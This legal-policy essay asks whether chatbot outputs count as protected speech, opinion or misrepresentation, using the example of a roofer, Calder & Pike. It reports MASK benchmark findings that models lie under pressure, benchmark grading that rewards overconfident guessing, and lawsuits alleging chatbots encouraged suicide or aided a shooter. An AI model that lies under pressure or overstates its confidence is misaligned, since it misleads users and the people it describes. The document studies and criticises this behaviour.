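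He is convincing about rootworms, but developers do train models to handle some subjects in a particular way. Volokh and his co-authors point out that companies choose the training sources and use human feedback to change the results. They compare an AI company to a publisher who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting without writing the stories himself. They concede that this argument may prove too much, since hiring and firing also affect what a company publishes, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect every such decision. The comparison is also weak because a newspaper's reporters, unlike a model, know what they wrote.

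A company can hold an opinion that none of its employees hold. If one analyst at a rating agency thinks a bond deserves A, another thinks it deserves BB, and they compromise on BBB, the agency publishes an opinion that neither analyst shares. A court would readily treat it as the agency's opinion, because the analysts knew what they were publishing and had authority to publish it.

A company can also adopt a method's results before seeing them. Zillow's house price estimates, for example, count as its opinions even though nobody there looks at each one. But Zillow chose a method for one narrow question and measures the method's errors. A developer could less plausibly adopt everything a chatbot might write, because the same model can call Calder & Pike reliable in one conversation and dubious in the next, and the developer would be adopting both answers. The developer could more plausibly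 adopt a class of answers it had tested, such as estimates of repair costs.

Developers may not want to adopt a model's answer as their own opinion. A company that uses a disclaimer to avoid vouching for an answer can't easily tell a judge that the answer was its considered opinion. If the company does vouch for the answer, users may fairly assume that it had grounds for it.

### Is the output protected speech?

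American lawyers have mostly debated this question under the First Amendment. Salib argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, because developers and users don't communicate their own thoughts through them and the model has no constitutional rights. In his view, a company's ownership of the model doesn't change this. He reads *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on corporate political spending, as giving companies speech rights only to protect the people who make them up. If none of those people is speaking through the model, the company has no speech rights in its output.

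Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think the strongest argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of readers, so it doesn't require a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on the rights of Americans who wanted to receive propaganda from a foreign government, and readers have a right to read Aristotle although he is long dead. If a state banned chatbots from criticising the government, users would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, and it would matter little to them whether a person or a machine had written those arguments.

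*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that the crash of a falling tree doesn't become speech because someone hears it. But people weigh and reject a chatbot's answers, which they can't do with a crash. Salib's narrower objection is better. He accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are weaker when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), for example, American academics lost their challenge to the government's refusal to admit a Belgian Marxist they wanted to hear.

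A Florida judge had the chance to settle some of this in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after allegedly becoming addicted to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies. The companies argued that users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, and according to Verfassungsblog (2025), they compared that output to the words of video game characters and of people on social media.

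In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But the Free Speech Center notes that she did let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". She also let product liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes two ways for the law to treat AI, as a speaker and as a product, and Conway's decision leaves both possible.

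Eric Goldman's blog calls her doubt about whether words are speech plainly wrong, and argues that the real question is who is speaking. It suggests that the companies avoided that question by relying on listeners' rights, because admitting to being publishers could have hurt them in a defamation case. A developer that wants a chatbot's answer protected as the developer's own opinion can't avoid the question.

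FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief arguing that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of both developers and users. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement in principle covered several similar suits. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) observes that the case ended without a definitive answer.

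The issue has since come up in a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

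Some scholars have proposed a test called "speech certainty", which counts words as speech only if the speaker knew what he said when he said it, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They conclude that the test excludes all output from systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's internal numbers. That would exclude much more than chatbot output. Salib notes that search engines once ranked pages by rules that people chose but now rely more on rules the software learned in training. The court that protected Google's rankings in 2003 might have less reason to do so today.

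At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that developers express themselves when they decide how strongly a chatbot should push back against its users. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC thought that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not. Both can be right, because a developer that trains its model to contradict users has chosen how people should converse without forming a view about Calder & Pike's invoices.

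Volokh has also argued, in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, that evidence of companies steering their models towards an ideology may suggest that the First Amendment protects the models' output. The more deliberately a developer steers its model's answers, the stronger its claim to be expressing itself, but under the FTC's draft policy, steering that it hides from users may be deceptive.

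Whether the First Amendment protects AI output doesn't decide whether a sentence is fact or opinion. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights and can still be liable for libel. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks AI output is probably protected but remains subject to defamation law, and Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, takes a similar view. If Salib is right that AI output isn't protected, the constitutional rules on fault might not apply to chatbots with full force, and a state might be able to make developers liable without proof of negligence. But the rule that a pure opinion can't defame anyone is also part of ordinary tort law, so a developer could still rely on it unless the state changed that too.

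### What sincerity could mean for a model

A person is sincere when he says what he thinks. Nobody can read a model's thoughts, if it has any, but researchers can ask it the same question under different conditions and compare the answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. If the model contradicts that answer under pressure, the benchmark counts the contradiction as a lie.

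Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of them unpublished so that developers can't train on them. Each concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which sets up a realistic situation where a false answer would serve some goal, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
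2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

MASK separates honesty from accuracy. Suppose a model says that the roofer Calder & Pike has no licence whenever it is asked neutrally, but assures a customer that it has one. MASK would count the assurance as a lie even if the roofer did have a licence. If the model had wrongly told everyone that the roofer was unlicensed, it would have been inaccurate but honest. The law can be more lenient, since under *Virginia Bankshares* a director who intends to lie is not liable if the statement turns out to be true.

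Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten. Grok 2 had the highest of these at 63%, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest at 26.6%. The benchmark doesn't count evasions or missing beliefs as lies, so the remaining examples were not all honest answers. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain some of the second result, because larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently and so more often had a "belief" to contradict. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a developer's progress on factual accuracy as evidence of candour.

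Simple remedies helped only partly. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) later used MASK to test another technique of this kind. The published rates above are for models from early 2025, so a court can't use them to determine how a chatbot on sale in late 2026 behaves.

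### Could this show that an opinion was "not actually held"?

One of the three routes to liability under *Omnicare* is that the speaker didn't hold the stated opinion. Suppose the contractor-finding website's chatbot tells the property manager, "I believe Calder & Pike is the safest choice", and the roofer pays the site a commission. Her lawyer could ask the same model to compare the local roofers without the website's instructions. If it consistently ranked Calder & Pike last, that would suggest the recommendation didn't reflect the system's own assessment of the evidence.

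The evidence would be stronger still if it showed that a person knew the truth. In one of the six kinds of pressure in MASK, the model privately receives true facts in its instructions and is encouraged to tell the user something else. A company that did this with its website's chatbot would have written the instructions itself. If they mentioned that Calder & Pike had lost its licence and told the chatbot to reassure customers anyway, the lawyer would hardly need a theory of machine belief, because someone at the company would have known about the licence.

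Without such a person, the contradiction between the model's answers is much weaker evidence, because it does not show that anyone at the company disbelieved the recommendation. A developer that had seen its model lie in 40% of tests would know that the model tended to lie, but not whether this particular statement was a lie. Walters had the same difficulty when he tried to use OpenAI's general warnings to prove actual malice.

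The benchmark also fits this use imperfectly. Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated questions, so they didn't test opinions such as "the safest choice". They assumed an intent to mislead from how they wrote the scenarios rather than looking for one in the model. In some scenarios a user asks for disinformation, and a model that complies may deceive other people without deceiving the user. They also measured only false statements, while the hardest *Omnicare* cases concern what the speaker left out.

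Errors in scoring matter more for one sentence than for an average over 1,500. People who checked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated scoring 86.4% of the time. In a separate check, the researchers took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked whether its earlier answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. A lawyer with only one disputed answer would want to repeat the test many times with the same model version and instructions, which the company may no longer have.

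The largest gap is that a model can pass a sincerity test and still mislead people. Suppose it answers "70%" every time someone asks how likely it is that Calder & Pike cheats insurers, even under pressure. That consistency doesn't show that the claims it rates at 70% are true 70% of the time, so the figure could still be worthless.

### A basis without a believer

Under the law of misrepresentation, a stated opinion can carry claims that don't depend on sincerity. In the Australian case about the Rembrandt notes, Justice Jagot read a AAA rating as making claims about what S&P believed, its grounds for that belief and the care it took in forming it. If a chatbot produces the rating, there may be no belief to describe, but the claims about grounds and care still refer to something.

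Justices Kagan and Scalia disagreed in *Omnicare*, and their tests apply differently to a model's output. Scalia's test depends on what the expert thought of the investigation, so when no expert thought anything, a court could apply it only to the employees who approved the product. A judge can apply Kagan's test to a chatbot's answer without finding anyone who believed it, because that test depends on what a reasonable reader would expect.

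A reader can reasonably expect the developer to know how reliable the model is on that kind of question. If the developer tested 400 of the model's "70%" claims about small businesses and found that 280 were true, the figure has a fair basis, with a margin of error of four or five percentage points. If only 120 were true, the developer's own records contradict the figure. If the developer never tested the model, the "70%" resembles a company's statement that it believes its conduct is lawful, made without consulting a lawyer.

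It is hard to decide what counts as the same kind of question. Good results on large listed companies are weak evidence of accuracy about a local roofer who barely appears in the training text, and a model that gets opening hours right may be very poor at detecting insurance fraud. But if the developer narrows the category to fraud by roofers in one county, it may have only five past cases to check. A court would have to accept a category somewhere between these extremes, and the developer should have to explain why the tests it relies on resemble the answer in dispute. When the chatbot has retrieved documents, the basis for its answer also includes what those documents contained and whether the answer reported them correctly.

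Reliability records would not give the developer a complete defence against Calder & Pike. The roofing firm could fairly object that 280 correct claims about other firms are no evidence that it billed for repairs it never made, and a defamation court would still have to decide what the sentence implied about this firm. The property manager's complaint is different because she wanted to know how much weight to give the chatbot's "70%", and the developer was far better placed to find out than she was.

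## How each classification changes the incentive to be calibrated

A developer can measure how often its model's "70%" claims about roofers are true. Its financial incentive to do so, and to make the chatbot state the right figure, depends partly on which statements it is liable for. The following example uses invented numbers to show how each legal rule affects this incentive.

### Three rules for the same developer

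Suppose a developer earns 1 unit of money each time its chatbot answers a question, and nothing when the chatbot declines. Suppose also that it must pay 4 units for every false answer, however carefully it trained the model. A true answer then leaves it 1 unit better off, and a false one leaves it 3 units worse off. If p is the chance that an answer is true, the developer can expect to make

1 − 4(1 − p) = 4p − 3

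from giving it. That is more than zero only when p is above 75%, so the developer will train the chatbot to answer above that level and to output "I don't know" below it.

This liability for every falsehood discourages guessing, but it gives the developer no reason to state a confidence level. If Calder & Pike is honest, the developer owes as much for saying "It is 70% likely that Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes" as for making the accusation without the percentage. The property manager can infer that any answer she gets is more than 75% likely to be true, but she can't tell whether it is 76% or 99% likely.

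If a disclaimer protects the developer completely, the developer earns 1 unit from every answer, true or false, so it will have the chatbot answer every question. The law gives it no reason to measure the chatbot's confidence, let alone report it. Customers might abandon a chatbot that is often wrong, but only over errors they discover, and a property manager who drops an honest roofer because of a false answer may never learn of her mistake.

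Under a fair-basis rule, the developer pays for the gap between the confidence its chatbot states and the confidence its own reliability records support. Suppose the payment is 4 times the square of the gap, and a flat assertion counts as 100% confidence. If the records show that claims of this kind are true 70% of the time, the developer pays nothing when the chatbot states 70% confidence, even if the particular claim is false. A flat assertion has a gap of 0.3, so the developer pays 4 × 0.3², or 0.36 units.

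The table shows what the developer earns on average from one answer.

| Chance that the claim is true | Liability for every falsehood | Immunity by disclaimer | Fair-basis rule, true chance stated | Fair-basis rule, certainty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 70% | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50% | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the fair-basis rule makes the true figure more profitable than a false one. No court applies any of these rules in pure form. For instance, American defamation law requires some fault, and the Georgia judge in *Walters* relied on more than a disclaimer.

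The fair-basis rule also leaves Calder & Pike without compensation if it is honest but loses a contract because of an accurate "70%". Suppose a false answer always does 4 units of harm, whatever its wording. A claim with a 50% chance of being true then does 2 units of harm on average and earns the developer 1, so liability for every falsehood would rightly stop the developer from making it. The fair-basis rule is better only if readers treat "50%" more cautiously than a flat accusation. The experiment in which people answered medical questions using a fictional search engine suggests that many do, though not all.

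### Why the best report is the true probability

A stricter rule would score each claim against the facts rather than against the developer's records. Call the stated confidence q. The developer pays (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so its average payment is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the probability q that the chatbot states, so the developer's average penalty is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.21 if the chatbot states 70%, 0.25 if it states either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it states certainty.

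The squaring is essential because damages proportional to the error would reward developers for exaggeration. If an AI said "70%" for claims that were true 70% of the time, its developer would pay 0.3 when a claim was true and 0.7 when it was false, or 0.42 on average. If the AI expressed certainty in the same claims, the developer would pay only 0.30 on average.

Scoring against the facts penalizes even a perfectly calibrated developer. The expected penalty for a claim with probability p of being true is p(1 − p), or 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%, so the developer has a reason to avoid uncertain questions. The fair-basis rule removes this penalty by comparing the stated figure with past records, but it also removes the incentive to distinguish more certain claims from less certain ones. Suppose half of a chatbot's claims have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 50% chance. If the chatbot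 stated "70%" every time, the records would support that figure, and the fair-basis rule would impose no penalty. Scoring against the facts would impose an average penalty of 0.21 per claim, compared with 0.17 if the chatbot stated the two figures separately.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A fair-basis rule is therefore not enough to produce informative answers unless customers also want them.

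Customer preferences can also encourage overconfidence. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) cites evidence that the people who rate answers during training find assertive ones more believable. Suppose that preference is worth 0.4 units to the developer for a claim stated with certainty, and proportionately less for lower figures. Under the fair-basis rule above, the developer would then profit most by overstating confidence by five percentage points, reporting a 70% claim as 75%. Doubling the penalty would only halve the exaggeration.

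### Tests that reward guessing

Developers face similar incentives long before anyone sues them, because they compete on benchmarks, or standard tests for models. Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations persist because of how these tests are usually graded. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. As with immunity by disclaimer, errors carry no penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but may still have ranked it below an answer containing hallucinations.

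Their remedy is to write a confidence target, t, into each question. The model learns that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that gains 1 for a true answer and loses 3 for a false one faces the same payoffs as the developer under liability for every falsehood, so it has the same 75% threshold.

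Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

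The scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* imply that this technique cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. Its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would give the model a lower score. When the models were told that they would lose a point for each error, the technique raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models.

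When the stated penalty was 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking technique, so they would have done better by declining every question. In the worked example, their developers would have lost money by letting them answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, though, and an ordinary mix of customers' questions would contain many more that the models could answer.

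### What developers promise and what tests find

OpenAI has published a ranking of its models' answers in which a correct answer is best, no answer is second and a wrong answer is worst. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call the ranking vague. The order is sensible, but it is compatible with very different confidence thresholds for answering. If a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns zero and a wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 9% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

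Anthropic's commitment refers to confidence directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for its model's values and behaviour, and says it plays a crucial role in training. Its honesty properties include being "calibrated" as well as truthful, according to *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi). That is closer to what a fair-basis rule would reward, because a test could show that a model falls short of it. A judge might compare it with S&P's promises of objectivity, which were specific enough to be false. But S&P was describing how it already worked, while Anthropic is describing what it intends, which is harder to disprove.

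Neither commitment guarantees the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released before the constitution, was one of the four models that scored below zero at the 3-point penalty. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review from November, reports that in the original SimpleQA study every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Training that rewards models for expressing uncertainty has since narrowed such gaps but not closed them. The review also cites a finding that leading models hallucinated in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence when they did.

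Models with similar knowledge can differ a lot in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have roughly the same accuracy, 57%, but "hallucination rates" of 86% and 36%. The hallucination rate is probably the share of the remaining 43% of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining. The site divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 produces about 1.5 confident falsehoods for every correct answer, but that calculation is wrong because the two figures can't both be shares of all the questions.

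On that reading, out of 100 questions GPT-5.5 gets about 37 wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 about 15. Under liability for every falsehood, GPT-5.5's developer would lose 54 units and Claude's would earn about 11. With immunity, GPT-5.5's developer would earn more, because its model answers more questions. The figures are second-hand and these aren't the companies' newest models, so the results are more useful for showing the size of the differences than for ranking the developers. They also measure only when a model declines to answer. A property manager who reads "70%" in an answer needs a test of whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate.

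### How developers could avoid each rule

If courts treated every hedged sentence as opinion, a developer could avoid the 4-unit payment by having its chatbot add "I think". Suppose the hedge makes an answer slightly less appealing, which loses the developer 0.1 units. The developer would then be better off hedging whenever 4(1 − p) is more than 0.1, which covers every claim less than 97.5% likely to be true. The property manager would see "I think" in front of both wild guesses and near certainties, and would learn almost nothing from it.

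Existing case law gives developers some reason to make their chatbots' sentences sound harder to verify. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes a long line of American cases that rejected liability for careless errors in publications. Other courts have allowed claims, at least when the error concerned an objective, verifiable fact.

Developers have attached blanket warnings to their products, and Wachter and colleagues collected examples from ChatGPT, Bard, Gemini and Bing. Google's notice for Gemini recommended a button for double-checking answers, then warned that the double-check could also be wrong. But the researchers found that expressions of confidence or doubt were rare in the answers themselves. This is roughly what we would expect if a general notice offers some legal protection and users like assertive answers, but it doesn't show that the companies chose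 their wording for legal reasons.

Liability for every falsehood can instead make a chatbot too cautious, because real damages can be far larger than 4 times what an answer earns. If a false answer costs the developer D times what an answer earns, the chatbot should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − 1/D. Suppose an answer earns one cent and a false accusation costs $10 on average, including those that never lead to a lawsuit. Then D is 1,000, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure. Few claims about a local roofer's honesty reach that level, so the developer would do best to have the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, even when a warning would be accurate.

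In two episodes already mentioned, companies chose blocking output over correcting it. According to noyb, OpenAI offered to block information about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong, but could not correct the date. The German clinic's fix for its chatbot included a filter on the word for "specialist", which presumably also stopped the chatbot from telling patients that the doctors were not specialists. Each company was responding to a specific complaint, so these episodes are weak evidence that developers generally avoid output about named people.

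A fair-basis rule could discourage developers from keeping records. The developer pays for the gap between its chatbot's figures and its records, and that gap can't be measured if it has no records. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that lawsuits create this incentive more generally, because test results give a plaintiff's lawyers evidence that the company knew about a risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive may be stronger for AI developers than for makers of other dangerous products, because no regulator requires AI developers to test.

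Tests can also help a defendant, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. He cites OpenAI's answer to a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. OpenAI relied on its testing as proof of reasonable care. The family alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. Neither side's account shows a developer avoiding measurement for legal reasons, such as fear of creating evidence, though a company that did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

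Courts could remove much of this incentive by treating a developer's lack of records as a lack of basis for the claim, in line with *Omnicare*. If a developer that had never tested its chatbot's "70%" claims had to pay at least as much as one whose records contradicted the figure, developers could no longer reduce their damages by not testing. Ramakrishnan would go further and have government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate their models' risks properly.

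### One sentence in court, many in calibration

A judge hearing Calder & Pike's case sees only one sentence from the chatbot. If that sentence gave a 90% chance that the roofer cheats insurers, and the roofer is honest, the accusation was false. But a well-calibrated model's 90% claims are false about one time in ten, so it will also sometimes produce a false accusation like this one.

A court can't judge a model's calibration from the disputed sentence or from a pile of similar complaints. People don't sue over true accusations, so nearly all the claims that reach a court will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A single false claim would be some evidence of overconfidence if true claims were just as likely to reach court, since a model whose "90%" claims are true only 60% of the time produces false ones four times as often as a calibrated model does.

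Testing the chatbot's calibration would require a random sample of its ordinary output. An auditor could draw 1,000 of its "90%" claims about small businesses, check each against outside records and count the true ones. A calibrated model should get about 900 right, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 20. A count of 870 would suggest mild overconfidence, while 600 would show that the 90% figure was badly wrong.

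Most chatbot answers don't contain a percentage, but an auditor can still test their calibration. Kalai and colleagues propose checking "behavioural calibration" by asking the model the same questions with different confidence targets and comparing its error rates. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, fewer than one in ten of its answers should be wrong. This tests whether the model declines to answer when it should, without the auditor having to decide what percentage "probably" stands for.

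Judges already use evidence of this kind. Ramakrishnan points out that they consider a whole product line's fatality rates in lawsuits over car design, and accident rates in lawsuits against employers for careless hiring or supervision. Nobody would have to trace a false sentence through a language model, just as nobody has to explain what happened in a driver's brain.

The plaintiff must still show that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that this requirement will often defeat negligence claims against AI developers, because nobody can show that more testing would have prevented a particular output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax it. He cites a ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi that lets a jury infer causation if an act was careless because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened.

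This reasoning would help the property manager. If the chatbot stated 90% confidence and the developer's records supported only 60%, she would ordinarily have to prove that a stated 60% would have stopped her from dropping the roofer. A jury following Calabresi could infer that, since overstating confidence is careless because it leads people to rely too heavily on claims.

For Calder & Pike, the same audit would bear only on fault. Good calibration would be evidence that the developer had taken care, which could defeat an allegation of negligence. It would matter much less once the roofer had complained, because the developer would then know about this particular claim, and its success with 900 others would not excuse repeating it.

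### Proposals for a duty of truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed judging AI systems on individual sentences, under a standard that they should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that a system of the day should have recognised as too likely to be false. Nobody would have to prove harm or intent, and the standard would become stricter as the technology improved. Certification bodies would assess systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements.

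Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty, which the MASK benchmark measures. Judging honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and a system that gains from a falsehood could pass the test by coming to believe it. The fair-basis rule has a similar weakness, because it rewards a developer for keeping flattering records. An outside auditor would be the obvious remedy, but Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture whoever decides what is true. The argument between the FTC and the states over "truthful outputs" suggests that this worry was justified.

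Wachter and colleagues are more concerned about "careless speech" than about flagrant inventions. They use the term for subtle errors, oversimplifications and biased answers given in a confident tone. Such answers may damage science and education over many years without giving any one person a reason to sue. Their survey of EU law found that existing duties to tell the truth are limited and mostly apply to particular sectors or professions. They propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose models to align them with "ground truth" and to draw on a wide and representative range of sources, with the public involved in deciding how. The University of Oxford (2024), in announcing the article, listed building confidence scores into outputs as one possible measure.

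Their proposal covers harms that defamation and misrepresentation law miss, but they are too pessimistic about what developers can do. They write that language models have no internal conception of confidence, and that eliminating hallucinations would require checking outputs against an exhaustive body of accepted truth. However, Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is accurate. A model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which doesn't require a list of all true facts. A duty to report confidence accurately would be easier to enforce than a duty to tell the truth, because an auditor would only have to establish the facts for a sample of answers.

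European data protection authorities already work with a narrower duty, the GDPR's accuracy principle. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Sweden's authority treats it as a practical tool against hallucinations. The principle helps people whom a chatbot describes wrongly, but it doesn't cover claims about companies or drugs.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that chatbot defamation requires no new rights, legal categories or legislation. If someone carelessly publishes a falsehood, it makes no difference whether the cause was their own mental lapse or a badly designed machine under their control. The argument is persuasive about fault, and a fair-basis rule wouldn't necessarily need legislation either, since *Omnicare* and the Restatement already contain most of it. But ordinary negligence law has developed around single errors, so judges would have to get used to asking for samples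 of a chatbot's outputs.

Safe harbours instead protect developers that follow approved practices. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests one as a compromise, in which the companies or a standards body would write best practices for security and reducing risk. A safe harbour for calibration might presume that a developer had a fair basis if an independent audit found that its model's "90%" claims were right between 87% and 93% of the time. That would give developers a strong reason to test their models and publish the results.

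The Institute for Law & AI (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, calls safe harbours "a risky strategy" because nobody yet knows how large the risks of AI are or which precautions work. The objection is weaker for calibration, because an audit measures calibration directly rather than a precaution that might improve it. It would still apply if the safe harbour covered kinds of questions the audit left out.

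Any such rule also has to settle whether the developer or the user should bear the loss. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system and can pay to check its answer. Making the expert liable encourages checking, while making the developer liable encourages investment in accuracy, which the expert can't observe. The paper finds that expert liability is preferable only when it leads to checking that matters, and that the case for developer liability grows as the technology improves. Better technology can also lead experts to stop checking when they still should.

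Their expert knows roughly how reliable the system is overall, but would need calibrated confidence to know how reliable each answer is. If half of a system's answers are 99% likely to be right and half are 81% likely, an expert who knows only the 90% average has to check all of them or none. An expert who sees the separate figures can check only the less reliable half.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the case for liability is strongest when a product harms outsiders, because they had no chance to negotiate. The property manager could choose a chatbot with a good audit and read the percentage before acting, but the roofer, Calder & Pike, never agreed to appear in the answer. A safe harbour based on calibration would therefore be much easier to justify against the property manager's claim than against the roofer's.
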